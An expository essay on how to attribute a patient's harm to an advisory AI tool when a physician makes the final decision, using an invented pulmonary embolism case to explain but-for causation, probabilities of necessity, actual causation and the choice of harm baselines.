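# Attributing harm to advisory AI when a human makes the final decision

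## When advice can be said to cause harm

Advisory AI is software whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. For example, a hospital program estimates the chance that a patient has a dangerous infection, and a doctor decides whether to treat. Banks, courts, employers and armed forces use similar programs to score loan applicants, defendants, job candidates and possible targets. The output can be a score, a label, a warning, a passage of text, or no warning when one was due. Any harm comes from what a person then does or fails to do. Because that person was free to ignore the output, it is hard to say whether the output caused the harm at all.

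This arrangement is best documented in medicine. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard model in which an algorithm uses a patient's electronic data to make a recommendation, and a clinician either accepts it or makes a different decision. In the paper's example, a system recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the clinician may decide against it after talking to the patient. National Health Service guidance in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision. Other tools make no recommendation and only show predictions, such as the risk of a heart attack under each treatment. These tools are also advisory, because the clinician bases the decision partly on their predictions.

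In an invented case, a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The department uses a tool to estimate her risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, and the estimate is low. The physician orders no scan and sends her home. She does have a clot, and she dies two days later.

The set-up is ordinary. *Machine learning improves prediction of pulmonary thromboembolism* (Yoon, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes using machine learning to predict lung clots in an emergency department, with fewer unnecessary scans as the benefit. Chest pain is among the most common symptoms of a lung clot but has many other causes, and fewer than 10% of the patients whom doctors evaluate for a clot have one, according to the American guideline on acute lung clots (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The scan exposes patients to radiation and can cause a reaction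 to the injected dye, so physicians try to scan only the patients whose risk warrants it. A tool that estimates the risk could help them decide whom to scan.

### The chain from output to injury

The tool's output caused the woman's death only if all of the following are true, whatever else went wrong that day. The tool received data about her (the input) and produced the low-risk estimate (the output). The physician saw the estimate (exposure), and seeing it changed the physician's decision. The physician then acted on the changed decision or, as here, omitted something because of it. Without that omission, she would have lived.

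An error can begin in the input, before the software runs. If nobody had recorded an earlier clot in her history, the tool may have calculated correctly from an incomplete record, and its output could still have misled the physician. Inputs can also reflect decisions the clinician has already made. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied a widely used warning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in two Texas emergency departments. They point out that a clinician's orders for antibiotics and blood cultures may influence the score. The output would then result partly from the decision it appears to prompt.

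Harm is hard to attribute to a missing alert. In the Texas data, no alert appeared in 3,180 of the 5,433 patient visits that involved sepsis. A missing alert can mislead only a clinician who was relying on one, so it made no difference to the many clinicians who had already recognized the infection.

People most often take for granted the link of exposure, meaning that the clinician saw the advice. The sepsis alert appears only when a clinician opens the patient's chart, so a score can cross the threshold without anyone seeing the alert. Shared health records, an older technology, also go unopened. Bowden and Coiera (2017), in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, reviewed studies of these records in urgent care, including an English evaluation in which clinicians opened the summary record in 21% of the encounters where one existed. *A Scalable Service to Improve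 Health Care Quality*, a plan for a trial of emailed performance feedback to clinicians, treats unopened messages as an expected point of failure. Even studies of the newest tools may not measure exposure. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, which covers several Korean hospitals, does not directly measure whether staff acknowledged the alerts or complied with them.

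An output that someone reads may still change nothing. Scottish clinicians in Bowden and Coiera's review reported that the shared record had changed the patient's management in only 20% of the cases where they opened it. When an output changes nothing, the reason is often that it came too late. In half of the 2,253 Texas visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that many clinicians were treating the disease independently of the software.

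A changed decision must also change the care the patient receives. A physician may order a scan that nobody performs, or a colleague may order one that the physician had decided against. When the result is an omission, as in the chest-pain case, there is no injury from a needle or a wrong drug to trace back. The missing scan matters only if it would have led to treatment that saved the patient's life. The last link is whether the harm would have happened anyway.

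### Why a wrong output, a wrong decision and a death are not enough

The facts of the chest-pain case fit several histories. In one, the physician examined the woman, settled on a strained muscle, and opened the tool afterwards to complete the paperwork. In another, the physician read the estimate first but was never going to scan a patient who looked so well. In a third, the low estimate persuaded the physician to skip the scan, but the clot was already so severe that she would have died even with a scan and prompt treatment. In a fourth, the physician was wavering, saw "low risk", and let her go, when a scan would have saved her. The tool's output, the physician's decision and the date of death are the same in all four, but the output caused her death only in the fourth.

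Clinical figures give a sense of how likely it is that she would have died anyway. *Performance of Microsoft Copilot in the Diagnostic Process of Pulmonary Embolism* quotes death rates of about 30% for patients with an untreated lung clot and 8% for those who receive timely treatment. Treatment therefore helps a great deal, but some treated patients still die. Patients who die soon after a clot also don't always die from it. *Differences in risk factors between all-cause and pulmonary embolism-related death* analyses a Japanese registry of 2,035 patients, in which 6.4% died within 30 days from any cause and 3.4% died from the clot itself. Almost half of the early deaths had another cause, so an investigator would want an autopsy before blaming anyone or anything for a missed clot.

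Data from large numbers of cases also give reason for caution in attributing a death to an earlier error. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, examined 302,837 emergency hospitalizations of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions, including lung clots. They counted a potential diagnostic error if an emergency department had seen the patient and sent them home in the preceding nine days. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, 15.7% of patients with a potential error died within 30 days, compared with 14.9% of those without one. The gap is real, and a potential error was also associated with higher mortality among patients with lung clots specifically. But patients with these conditions often die even when no one has sent them home first.

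For bleeding inside the brain, the pattern reversed, with 31.5% of patients dying after a potential error and 37.5% dying without one. The likely explanation is that patients who looked well enough to go home, and who lived to come back, had milder bleeds, since early discharge presumably does not protect anyone. Simply counting deaths after errors does not account for this difference in severity.

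### Causation, fault and responsibility

When people ask whether the tool was "responsible" for the woman's death, they may be asking whether its output contributed to the death, whether anyone did something wrong, or who should answer for it by explaining, apologizing, paying or accepting punishment. Settling one of these questions may not settle the others.

Causation without fault is common in medicine. A reader replying to de Kok, in *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, an essay on injuries from medical AI, gives the example of a bruise caused by the needle in a blood test where nobody did anything wrong. The chest-pain case could also involve harm without fault. Creager and colleagues put the accepted failure rate for diagnostic tools in this field at 2%. If a tool that just meets this standard clears 1,000 patients, about 20 of them will have a clot. The woman may have been one of the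 20, even if the software performed to specification and the physician used it as intended. The output would then have misled the physician, and perhaps caused the woman's death, without any software defect or negligence by the physician.

A developer can also be at fault without causing harm. Suppose the developer carelessly failed to test the tool on patients like her, but the physician never looked at the screen. The developer's carelessness then had no effect on her.

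*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal responsibility (being a cause of something), role responsibility (having a duty attached to one's job), legal liability and moral responsibility. On this account, legal liability and moral responsibility both require causation, but causation alone is not enough to establish either. Negligence, for instance, also requires a duty of care and a breach of it. Blame requires that the person could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the result.

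Vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrong, is only an apparent exception to the requirement of a cause. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. Someone's conduct must still have caused the harm, though.

Porter and colleagues also mark the outputs of an AI system with a star, as decisions\* and omissions\*, to distinguish them from human ones, because they hold that software can be a cause but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. Investigators who find that the low-risk estimate contributed to the death must therefore still examine the roles of the people who built, bought, configured and used the tool.

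Some safety investigators prefer to avoid causal language altogether. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises against the word "cause" because it is "strongly associated with blame and liability". The worry is reasonable, since staff who expect blame will say less. But investigators need to say what contributed to a death in order to say what should change, and firmly separating cause from fault is a less damaging way to address the worry.

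### Whether such outputs can kill, and whether this one did

General causation concerns kinds of things, such as whether cigarette smoking causes cancer, while single-case causation concerns one event, such as whether hydrogen caused a particular explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives both examples as factual questions that courts must settle with the best available science, but the two types of question call for different evidence.

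For advisory AI, the general question is whether a certain kind of output, such as false reassurance about lung clots, can lead to deaths. Researchers can answer it by comparing many decisions made with and without the tool. The single-case question is whether a particular estimate led to a particular patient's death. The evidence for that is what the physician saw, when they saw it, and what they already had in mind.

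Knowing how often a tool's advice causes harm does not fully settle whether it did so in a particular case, and vice versa. Suppose a good study finds that in one case out of four, a false low-risk estimate makes a physician skip a scan they would otherwise have ordered. That would establish that such estimates can do harm, but the estimate still might not have changed the decision of the woman's physician. Conversely, a single proven case shows that such a death can happen, but not how often. A tool can even prevent more deaths than it causes and still have caused hers. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw the tool cares mostly about the balance across all patients, while her family wants to know whether it caused her death.

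### The free decision and the intended influence

People who argue about these cases tend to start from one of two positions, and each has something to be said for it.

One position is that the physician's decision caused the harm. The physician knew that the estimate was only an estimate, and could have examined the woman, questioned her and ordered the scan. On this view, the software does not act through a person who chooses freely. Hart and Tony Honoré gave voluntary human choice a special place in their theory of legal causation, and Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues from psychology experiments that ordinary people pick out causes in this way. The position also gives physicians a reason to think before accepting an estimate, because they cannot blame the software afterwards.

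The opposing position is that advice can indirectly cause harm because it is meant to influence decisions. A hospital, for example, buys a risk tool so that physicians will scan some patients and not others. If the tool has the intended kind of effect on a decision, and the decision kills someone, the output is an indirect cause of the death. Anyone who credits the tool with sparing patients needless scans accepts that its outputs can have effects through physicians' free decisions, and cannot consistently deny this when a patient dies. A widely used definition of an AI incident fits this position because it includes events in which a system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Whose Risks Count?* to identify 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. In Anglo-American law, a later human act breaks the causal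 chain only under strict conditions, which carelessness alone does not meet.

Porter and colleagues accept that many things can count as causes of a harm. An actor or event need only be *a* cause, so there is no need to identify the most important one. They suggest asking whether it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. The estimate, the physician's trust in it, the clot and the lack of treatment might form such a set. The physician's textbooks, a crowded waiting room and a colleague's passing remark may also have influenced the decision, and any of them would qualify if it played a comparable role. That seems right, though some may object that it is too broad. Deciding which contributors deserve criticism is a question of fault, which can be considered later.

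The experiments Summers relies on concern which of several causes people select, and a contributor that nobody selects has still contributed. The free-decision position is therefore more convincing about who should answer for the death than about what caused it, which resolves much of the disagreement. People also do not seem to clear the adviser entirely. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged decision-makers who had followed selfish advice, on a scale where higher scores meant the adviser bore more of the responsibility. The average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, a small difference.

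The remaining dispute is over how free the decision was, which varies between systems. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated AI either left participants all six possible responses to an emergency or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The design reflects a worry that such restriction can improve safety while undermining the moral responsibility that human oversight was supposed to secure, since an overseer with only one option left hardly makes the decision.

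The physician in the chest-pain case had every option open, which favours the free-decision position. But a physician can be less free in practice than on paper. *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability in healthcare, considers software that filters out images that appear clearly negative before a doctor looks at them. The doctor can still review those images but becomes less likely to, and following the software can also look legally safer. A low-risk label on a patient with chest pain may influence a physician in the same way. How strongly it influenced this physician is a question of fact that neither position can settle in advance.

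## Comparing what happened with what would have happened

The simplest test of causation compares what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. Under this but-for test, the low-risk estimate caused the woman's death if she would have lived without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes the test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits. Nobody can observe the alternative, so applying the test requires a model of how the estimate, the decision and the death depend on one another.

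A structural causal model is a list of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Three variables are enough for the chest-pain case. X is the output, M is whether the physician misses the clot, and Y is whether the woman dies:

M = f(X, U)

Y = g(M, V)

U stands for everything else that affects the decision, such as the physician's skill and how ill the woman looks. V stands for everything else that affects her survival, such as the size of the clot. X appears in the equation for M but not in the one for Y, so the output can affect her survival only through the decision. To answer the but-for question, an investigator keeps U and V as they were that day, replaces the output with an alternative, and works out M and then Y. This works even though the physician is free to ignore the estimate, because the equation for M only describes what this physician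 would have decided after seeing each possible output.

Nobody knows U and V for a particular patient. An investigator usually has only rates from many cases, which can give at best a probability.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity, or PN, as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both the exposure and the harm did occur. In their notation x is the exposure, x' its absence, y the harm and y' its absence:

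PN = P(y' if x' | x, y)

A trial shows how often patients die with and without a tool. The probability of necessity (PN) concerns only patients who were exposed to the tool and died, and we can't observe whether they would have survived without it. Death rates alone therefore usually give a range for PN rather than a single value.

The range is easiest to calculate when exposure is as good as random, meaning that the people who get the wrong output would otherwise have fared no differently from anyone else. Tian and Pearl show that PN then lies between these limits:

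lower limit: max(0, (P(y|x) − P(y|x')) / P(y|x))

upper limit: min(1, (1 − P(y|x')) / P(y|x))

Suppose harm follows in 50 of 100 exposed people and in 20 of 100 unexposed people. Then about 20 of the exposed people would have been harmed anyway. Even if all 20 are among the 50 who were harmed, the exposure accounts for the other 30, so PN is at least 30/50, or 0.6. PN could be as high as 1, because the about 80 exposed people who would have escaped harm without the exposure could include all 50 who were harmed.

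The lower limit is the exact value if the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone, an assumption called monotonicity. The 20 people who would have been harmed anyway must then all be among the 50 who are harmed when exposed.

The lower limit also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk (the rate of harm with the exposure divided by the rate without it). This limit exceeds one half when the exposure more than doubles the risk, which matters in courts that require a cause to be more probable than not.

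### The chest-pain case in numbers

The following rates are invented, and real miss rates would have to come from studies of how advice changes decisions. Physicians miss a lung clot in 20% of cases without advice, in 50% after a wrong low-risk estimate and in 5% after a correct high-risk one. Of the patients whose clot is missed, 25% die. Of those whose clot is detected, 5% die. For every 1,000 patients with a clot, this gives:

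| What the physician sees | Clots missed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 200 | 90 |
| Wrong low-risk estimate | 500 | 150 |
| Correct high-risk estimate | 50 | 60 |

We take no advice as the baseline and assume monotonicity for now. The wrong estimate was necessary for the miss with probability (0.50 − 0.20)/0.50 = 0.6. The miss was necessary for the death with probability (0.25 − 0.05)/0.25 = 0.8. If the two links are independent, the estimate was necessary for the death with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

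Counting patients gives the same answer. After a wrong estimate, 500 of the 1,000 clots go undetected and 125 of those patients die. Of the 125, 75 had a physician who would have found the clot without the tool. Of those 75, 60 would have survived with treatment, and 60 out of 125 is 0.48.

So the estimate probably caused the miss, and the miss probably caused the death, but the probability that the estimate caused the death is slightly below one half. An investigator who establishes each link separately on the balance of probabilities is therefore mistaken to treat the whole chain as established. The mistake gets worse with more links, since three independent links with a probability of 0.7 each give the chain a probability of only 0.34.

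The wrong estimate probably did not cause the woman's death if the baseline is having no tool, but the same facts lead to the opposite conclusion if the baseline is correct advice. The estimate was then necessary for the miss with probability (0.50 − 0.05)/0.50 = 0.9, and the probability that it caused her death is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The figure also depends on what the investigator knows about the case. Someone who knew only that the estimate was wrong and that the patient died would have to include the 25 deaths among patients whose clots physicians found despite the estimate. The figure for the comparison with no advice would then be 60 out of 150, or 0.40. Learning that the physician missed the clot raises it to 0.48.

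### What the calculation assumes

Monotonicity could fail at both links. A low estimate might remind a distracted physician to consider a clot, or provoke a sceptical one into ordering a scan. Blood thinners, the usual treatment, sometimes cause fatal bleeding. Suppose that, of the 200 physicians who would miss the clot unaided, 50 find it after seeing the wrong estimate. Then 150 would miss it either way, so the estimate caused 350 of the 500 misses, not 300. Suppose also that 5 of the 500 patients with missed clots survived but would have died from treatment. Then 20 of the 125 who died would have died even with detection, not 25. The first link rises to 350/500, or 0.70, the second to 105/125, or 0.84, and the chain to 0.59.

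Without monotonicity, then, 0.48 is only a lower bound, and the upper bound is 1. The true value can be higher than 0.48 because the overall rates show only the net effect. If the wrong estimate helped some patients, it must have hurt correspondingly more of the others to produce the same total.

The 0.48 figure also depends on the independence assumption, and could be too low or too high if that assumption is wrong. If the clots that physicians miss unaided are mostly small, those misses are less often fatal, so more of the 125 deaths follow from misses that the estimate caused, and 0.48 is too low. If physicians mostly miss clots in frail patients whose other illnesses hide the symptoms, 0.48 is too high and is no longer a lower bound.

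The equations also assume that the same physician, in the same circumstances and with the same output, would always make the same decision, but a wavering physician might have decided differently. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) allows for decisions that are partly chance, and proves that the bounds that hold without further assumptions stay the same. But the exact value can be very different. If there are no hidden factors, PN is the probability of avoiding the harm under the baseline, because the baseline outcome would be a new, independent chance event. For the chest-pain rates, PN is 0.80 for the miss, 0.95 for the death and 0.76 for the chain.

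The same rates support 0.48 or 0.76, depending on whether physicians differ from one another or each of them is unpredictable. Presumably both are partly true. Physicians differ in skill and patients differ in how ill they look, so it is hard to believe that there are no hidden factors. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes a similar problem for series of decisions by several agents. Different models can fit the same behaviour perfectly and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise, so more data of the same kind would not show which model is right.

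Finally, exposure may be far from random. Physicians might open an optional tool mainly for patients who puzzle them, and those patients might do worse anyway. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much this can matter. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, so the simple formula gives a probability of necessity (PN) of only 0.125. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 who take it die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who don't.

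The drug looks protective outside the trial, but the combined data prove the opposite for the patients who took it and died. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 people would die if nobody took the drug. The non-takers who died already make up 14 in every 1,000 of the whole population, takers included. That leaves no takers who would have died without the drug, so for a taker who died, PN is 1. The dying patients had evidently avoided it. Tian and Pearl's general lower bound, which does not need random exposure, captures this reasoning:

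PN ≥ (P(y) − P(y if nobody is exposed)) / P(x and y)

Here the formula gives (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. The numbers are contrived, as they admit, but the method would suit advisory AI. Investigators could learn more about a single death by combining a trial of a tool with records of when physicians choose to consult it than by using the trial alone.

The same approach extends to outputs and injuries that come in degrees, as they often do. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives bounds for exposures and outcomes with more than two values. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) covers outcomes that can be ranked, such as grades of disability, and its bounds match Tian and Pearl's when the outcome is yes or no.

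### Where the but-for test fails

Of the 125 patients who died after a missed clot, 50 had a physician who would have missed it anyway. Under this calculation, the estimate was not a cause in any of those 50 cases, which seems wrong for some of them.

Halpern illustrates the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. Under the but-for test, her throw was therefore not the cause, though almost everyone thinks it was. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced.

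A physician can be in the same position. Suppose she reads the low estimate and stops investigating. Without the estimate, she would have pressed on the woman's chest, found it tender, and settled on a strained muscle. She would have missed the clot either way, but she in fact missed it because of the estimate.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation for such cases. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a modified version with three conditions. The suspected cause and the effect must both have happened. Changing the cause must change the effect when some other variables, possibly none, keep their actual values. The cause must contain no unnecessary parts.

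To apply this definition to the physician, an investigator adds a variable for whether she made the muscle-strain error. She did not make it, because she never got that far. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the estimate, the physician finds the clot, so the estimate was a cause of the miss. If she had already settled on a strained muscle before opening the tool, however, removing the estimate would change nothing, whatever else was held fixed. The definition separates these two cases, which the but-for test treats alike, provided there is evidence of what she was thinking.

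Two sources of wrong advice raise a different problem, called overdetermination. Suppose the tool shows a low estimate, a senior colleague independently says "low risk", and either would have been enough to persuade the physician. If one were removed, the other would still have led to the miss, so neither caused it under the but-for test. This is odd, because the colleague's opinion would clearly have been a cause if it had been the only wrong advice.

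Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give a real example of this structure. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner later proves innocent, neither could have prevented the execution alone, even if one decided after the other. The same could happen in a hospital that orders a scan only when both the software and the physician recommend it.

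The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") was designed for cases like this. A condition is a cause if it was needed to make a set of conditions that actually existed sufficient for the outcome. Porter and colleagues propose essentially the same test for AI harms. Here, the tool's estimate, the physician's trust in it and the presence of the clot were sufficient for a missed diagnosis, even without the colleague's opinion. Without the estimate, the other two conditions would not have been sufficient, so the estimate is a cause. The colleague's opinion is a cause by the same reasoning.

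Halpern and Pearl's approach gives nearly the same answer. The earlier version lets the investigator suppose that the other piece of advice was absent, so each piece is a cause. Halpern explains this version with a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist. The modified version keeps the other piece of advice as it was, so the two pieces together are a cause and each is part of it. For an investigation, the versions differ mostly in wording, and how to divide the blame between the two sources of advice is a separate question.

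### Objections to the alternatives

Halpern argues that the word "sufficient" in the NESS test is unclear. He discusses a case of Wright's in which Pamela drinks poisoned tea, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The tea being poisoned and Pamela drinking it seem to form a sufficient set for her death, which would make the poison a cause. Wright replies that the set must also include her being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objects that the smaller set is just as sufficient, since she dies either way. He adds that if extra conditions are needed, it is unclear where to stop, for example whether the set must also state that nobody gave her an antidote.

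*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) defines sufficiency using the equations of a causal model. A set of conditions is sufficient if the equation for the effect yields that effect whatever values the other variables take. Beckers also requires that at least one alternative to the supposed cause would not have been sufficient for the effect. This makes the test precise, but the investigator still has to decide what goes into the model.

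Halpern and Pearl's definition sometimes has the opposite fault and finds too many causes. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a drowning soldier whose officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy marksman will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and another will shoot him if the officer stays. The officer stays, and the second marksman kills the soldier. The definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first marksman did not fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. It therefore counts the officer's decision as a cause of the death, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

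Much the same applies to a patient whose clot was missed but who would have bled to death on blood thinners. It seems right that the clot killed her, but it is less clear that the wrong estimate did.

Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss another awkward case. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there. The man survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, he dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee. This weakness matters for advisory AI because people respond to its output. An investigator who changes the output but keeps a later human action fixed may describe something no physician would have done.

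Such errors also seem to occur outside philosophers' examples. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game with 12 actions per game and checked which actions counted as causes under the definitions. In most games, at least two actions violated a condition the researchers had proposed to respect how decisions depend on earlier events. The plain but-for test did worse, with three or more such actions.

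Every approach also depends on which alternatives the model allows. In an example that Halpern takes from Wright, one factory releases 15 units of waste, another releases 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first factory could only have released all 15 units or none, the second is not a cause. If the first could have released 4 units, the second is a cause, because its 13 units would then have made the difference. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage, since it moves the argument to whether the model describes the situation correctly. That is fair, but a definition then cannot settle a dispute between a hospital and a developer who disagree about the model.

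The but-for test is still the best place for an investigator to start, because it is simple and gives the right answer in most cases. The other definitions are worth the extra effort when there is evidence of a second source of error that could have caused the same harm.

### When the tool stays silent

Causal models treat silence as a possible value of the AI's output, so a missing warning can be a cause. But many other omissions can then count as causes too. Halpern asks whether, when a doctor fails to treat a patient, the 99 other doctors who did not treat him are also causes. On a plain reading they are, since treatment by any of them would have helped. Most people would name only the doctor whose job it was to treat him, and Halpern describes a refinement that considers what is normal or expected.

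Suppose the tool in the chest-pain case shows nothing, and physicians who see nothing behave exactly as they would without a tool, missing 20% of clots either way. If the baseline is no tool, and assuming monotonicity, the probability that the silence was necessary for the miss is zero. If the baseline is a correct warning, that probability is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.20 = 0.75. The probability that the silence was necessary for the death is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, compared with zero under the no-tool baseline.

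If physicians take the tool's silence as reassurance, they will miss more than 20% of clots, and the silence does harm even compared with having no tool. The software's error rate doesn't show whether physicians use the tool this way.

### Harm compared with what

Causing a person's death usually means harming them, but philosophers and computer scientists have argued about baselines most in the theory of harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues quantify this. They choose a default action, work out how the person might have fared under it given everything that actually happened, and average the amount by which the person would have been better off. Outcomes in which the person would have been worse off count as zero.

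If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm done to a patient who died is the probability that she would have lived under the default. For the woman with chest pain, the harm is 0.48 if the default is no advice and 0.72 if it is correct advice.

Richens and colleagues show why harm needs separate attention by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival rates don't distinguish the treatments, because 80% of patients survive under either one. But only the second treatment kills people who would have lived untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients.

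Advisory tools can hide harm in the same way. Suppose the chest-pain tool gives a correct estimate for 900 of 1,000 patients with clots and a wrong one for the other 100. At the invented rates, 69 of the 1,000 die, compared with 90 without the tool. If correct estimates never hurt and wrong ones never help, the correct estimates prevented 27 deaths and the wrong ones caused 6, but a hospital that looks only at the total sees just the net reduction of 21 deaths.

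Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute over such a case. A system that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. Both sides agree that a human reader would probably have saved the patient. The family compares the death with that outcome, but the hospital might reply that using the system was the best available policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

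If the hospital's baseline is to use the system as it is, the baseline is the same as what actually happened, so no error of the system can count as harming anyone. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection to Richens and colleagues' use of default actions. A doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient who then has a rare, severe allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient, even though prescribing it was normal. Richens and colleagues answer that the default need not be the normal action. If the question is whether the drug did harm, the natural default is to give no drug.

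Beckers and colleagues prefer to set a default level of well-being. On their definition, an event harms a person if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative would have led to a better one. This definition handles the allergic reaction without naming a default action. It also implies that failing to give a friend a present is not harm, because nobody was entitled to expect one. People can disagree about the right default level, just as they disagree about the right default action. Beckers and colleagues accept this, and regard it as a strength that their definition shows where people disagree.

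They also show that the baseline can depend on which options are considered. A self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over after an alert. The car steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. The manufacturer compares this outcome with a worse crash into the stationary car. Bob compares it with what would have happened if the car had alerted him, when he believes he could have steered clear. Both may be reasoning correctly from the options they consider, and the manufacturer chose its options when it designed the car.

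A common baseline for advisory AI is what people would have done alone. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) calls a bad outcome "avoidable" if it would not have occurred in a system where humans made every decision, and "inevitable" if it would have. This comparison works well while people still know how to do the job unaided, but less well once a hospital has used a tool for years. Its physicians may have lost practice and its managers may have cut the staff who once double-checked the scans, so the human-only baseline may assume skills and staff the hospital no longer has.

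The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a tool should compare it with whatever physicians would use instead, which may be a rival product or nothing. A developer looking for faults should compare the wrong estimate with a correct one. The choice is harder for a grieving family, because no tool can give correct advice in every case. If correct advice is the baseline, even false reassurance within the accepted 2% failure rate can be a cause of death. A finding of causation should therefore always state the alternative used for comparison, because a claim such as "the estimate probably caused her death" is incomplete without it.

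## How a wrong diagnostic test injures through a decision

Diagnostic tests raise the same problem as advisory AI, and medicine has dealt with it for much longer. Drawing blood may leave a bruise, but a wrong blood result does harm only if someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory* (van Moll, Egberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from a Dutch hospital. A baby's level of lipase, an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed, appeared to jump from 51 to 858 in a day. Doctors suspected pancreatitis and began giving the baby extra fluids. The next day an ultrasound showed no sign of the disease, and a repeat analysis of the test that had given 858 gave 28.

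Researchers such as Bossuyt and McCaffery, and Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues (2012), call the route from test to injury a test-treatment pathway. The test result affects the diagnosis, the diagnosis affects the choice of treatment, and the treatment affects the outcome. The error can stop mattering at any of these steps. The baby's doctors might have found 858 implausible and repeated the test before giving extra fluids, or the fluids might have made no difference to the baby's health.

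A correct result can also fail to help. *Test evaluation trials present different challenges for trial managers* (Rick, Mallett and colleagues, 2020) discusses a study of tests for ovarian cancer. The benefit of a new test will depend on whether family doctors trust it enough to stop referring women to hospital, and nobody knows how accurate it would have to be for them to do so.

### Two ways to measure the effect of a test

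The most direct method is a test-treatment trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to have a test or not, let doctors treat them based on the results, and compare the two groups' outcomes. The comparison includes effects that nobody anticipated, such as a patient ignoring new symptoms after a reassuring result. But it gives only the net effect on all patients, so it doesn't show which step went wrong or which patients the test harmed.

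These trials also need many patients, because a test affects the outcome mainly for those whose treatment it changes. With the invented chest-pain tool, 69 of every 1,000 patients with a clot die, compared with 90 without the tool. Nobody knows in advance who has a clot, so a trial must include everyone being evaluated for one. If 10% of them have a clot, the trial has to distinguish 6.9 deaths per 1,000 patients from 9.0. At the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 28,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more once we count deaths from other causes. The developer may well have replaced the software by the time the trial ends.

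Researchers therefore often use weaker methods than a randomized trial of patients' outcomes. One cancer-imaging study in Rick and colleagues' paper compares the decisions that medical teams make after different sets of scans. This is cheaper and faster than such a trial but more open to bias, because it is hard to keep the teams unaware of which scans they are using and to record decisions as they happen. In another study, clinicians judged a test's value using cases outside the clinic, which may exaggerate the test's influence. When a test is unproven, researchers may hide its results from the treating doctors. This protects patients and still lets researchers measure the test's accuracy, but not how its results would change decisions.

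The main alternative to a full trial is the linked-evidence method, which combines separate studies of each step:

harm per patient = error rate × share of decisions changed × effect of the changed treatment

The chest-pain tool's estimate is wrong for 10% of patients with clots. A wrong estimate raises the share of missed clots by 30 percentage points, and missing a clot raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points. Multiplying these gives 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.006, or six deaths per 1,000 patients with clots. A similar calculation for correct estimates gives the 27 deaths that the tool prevents.

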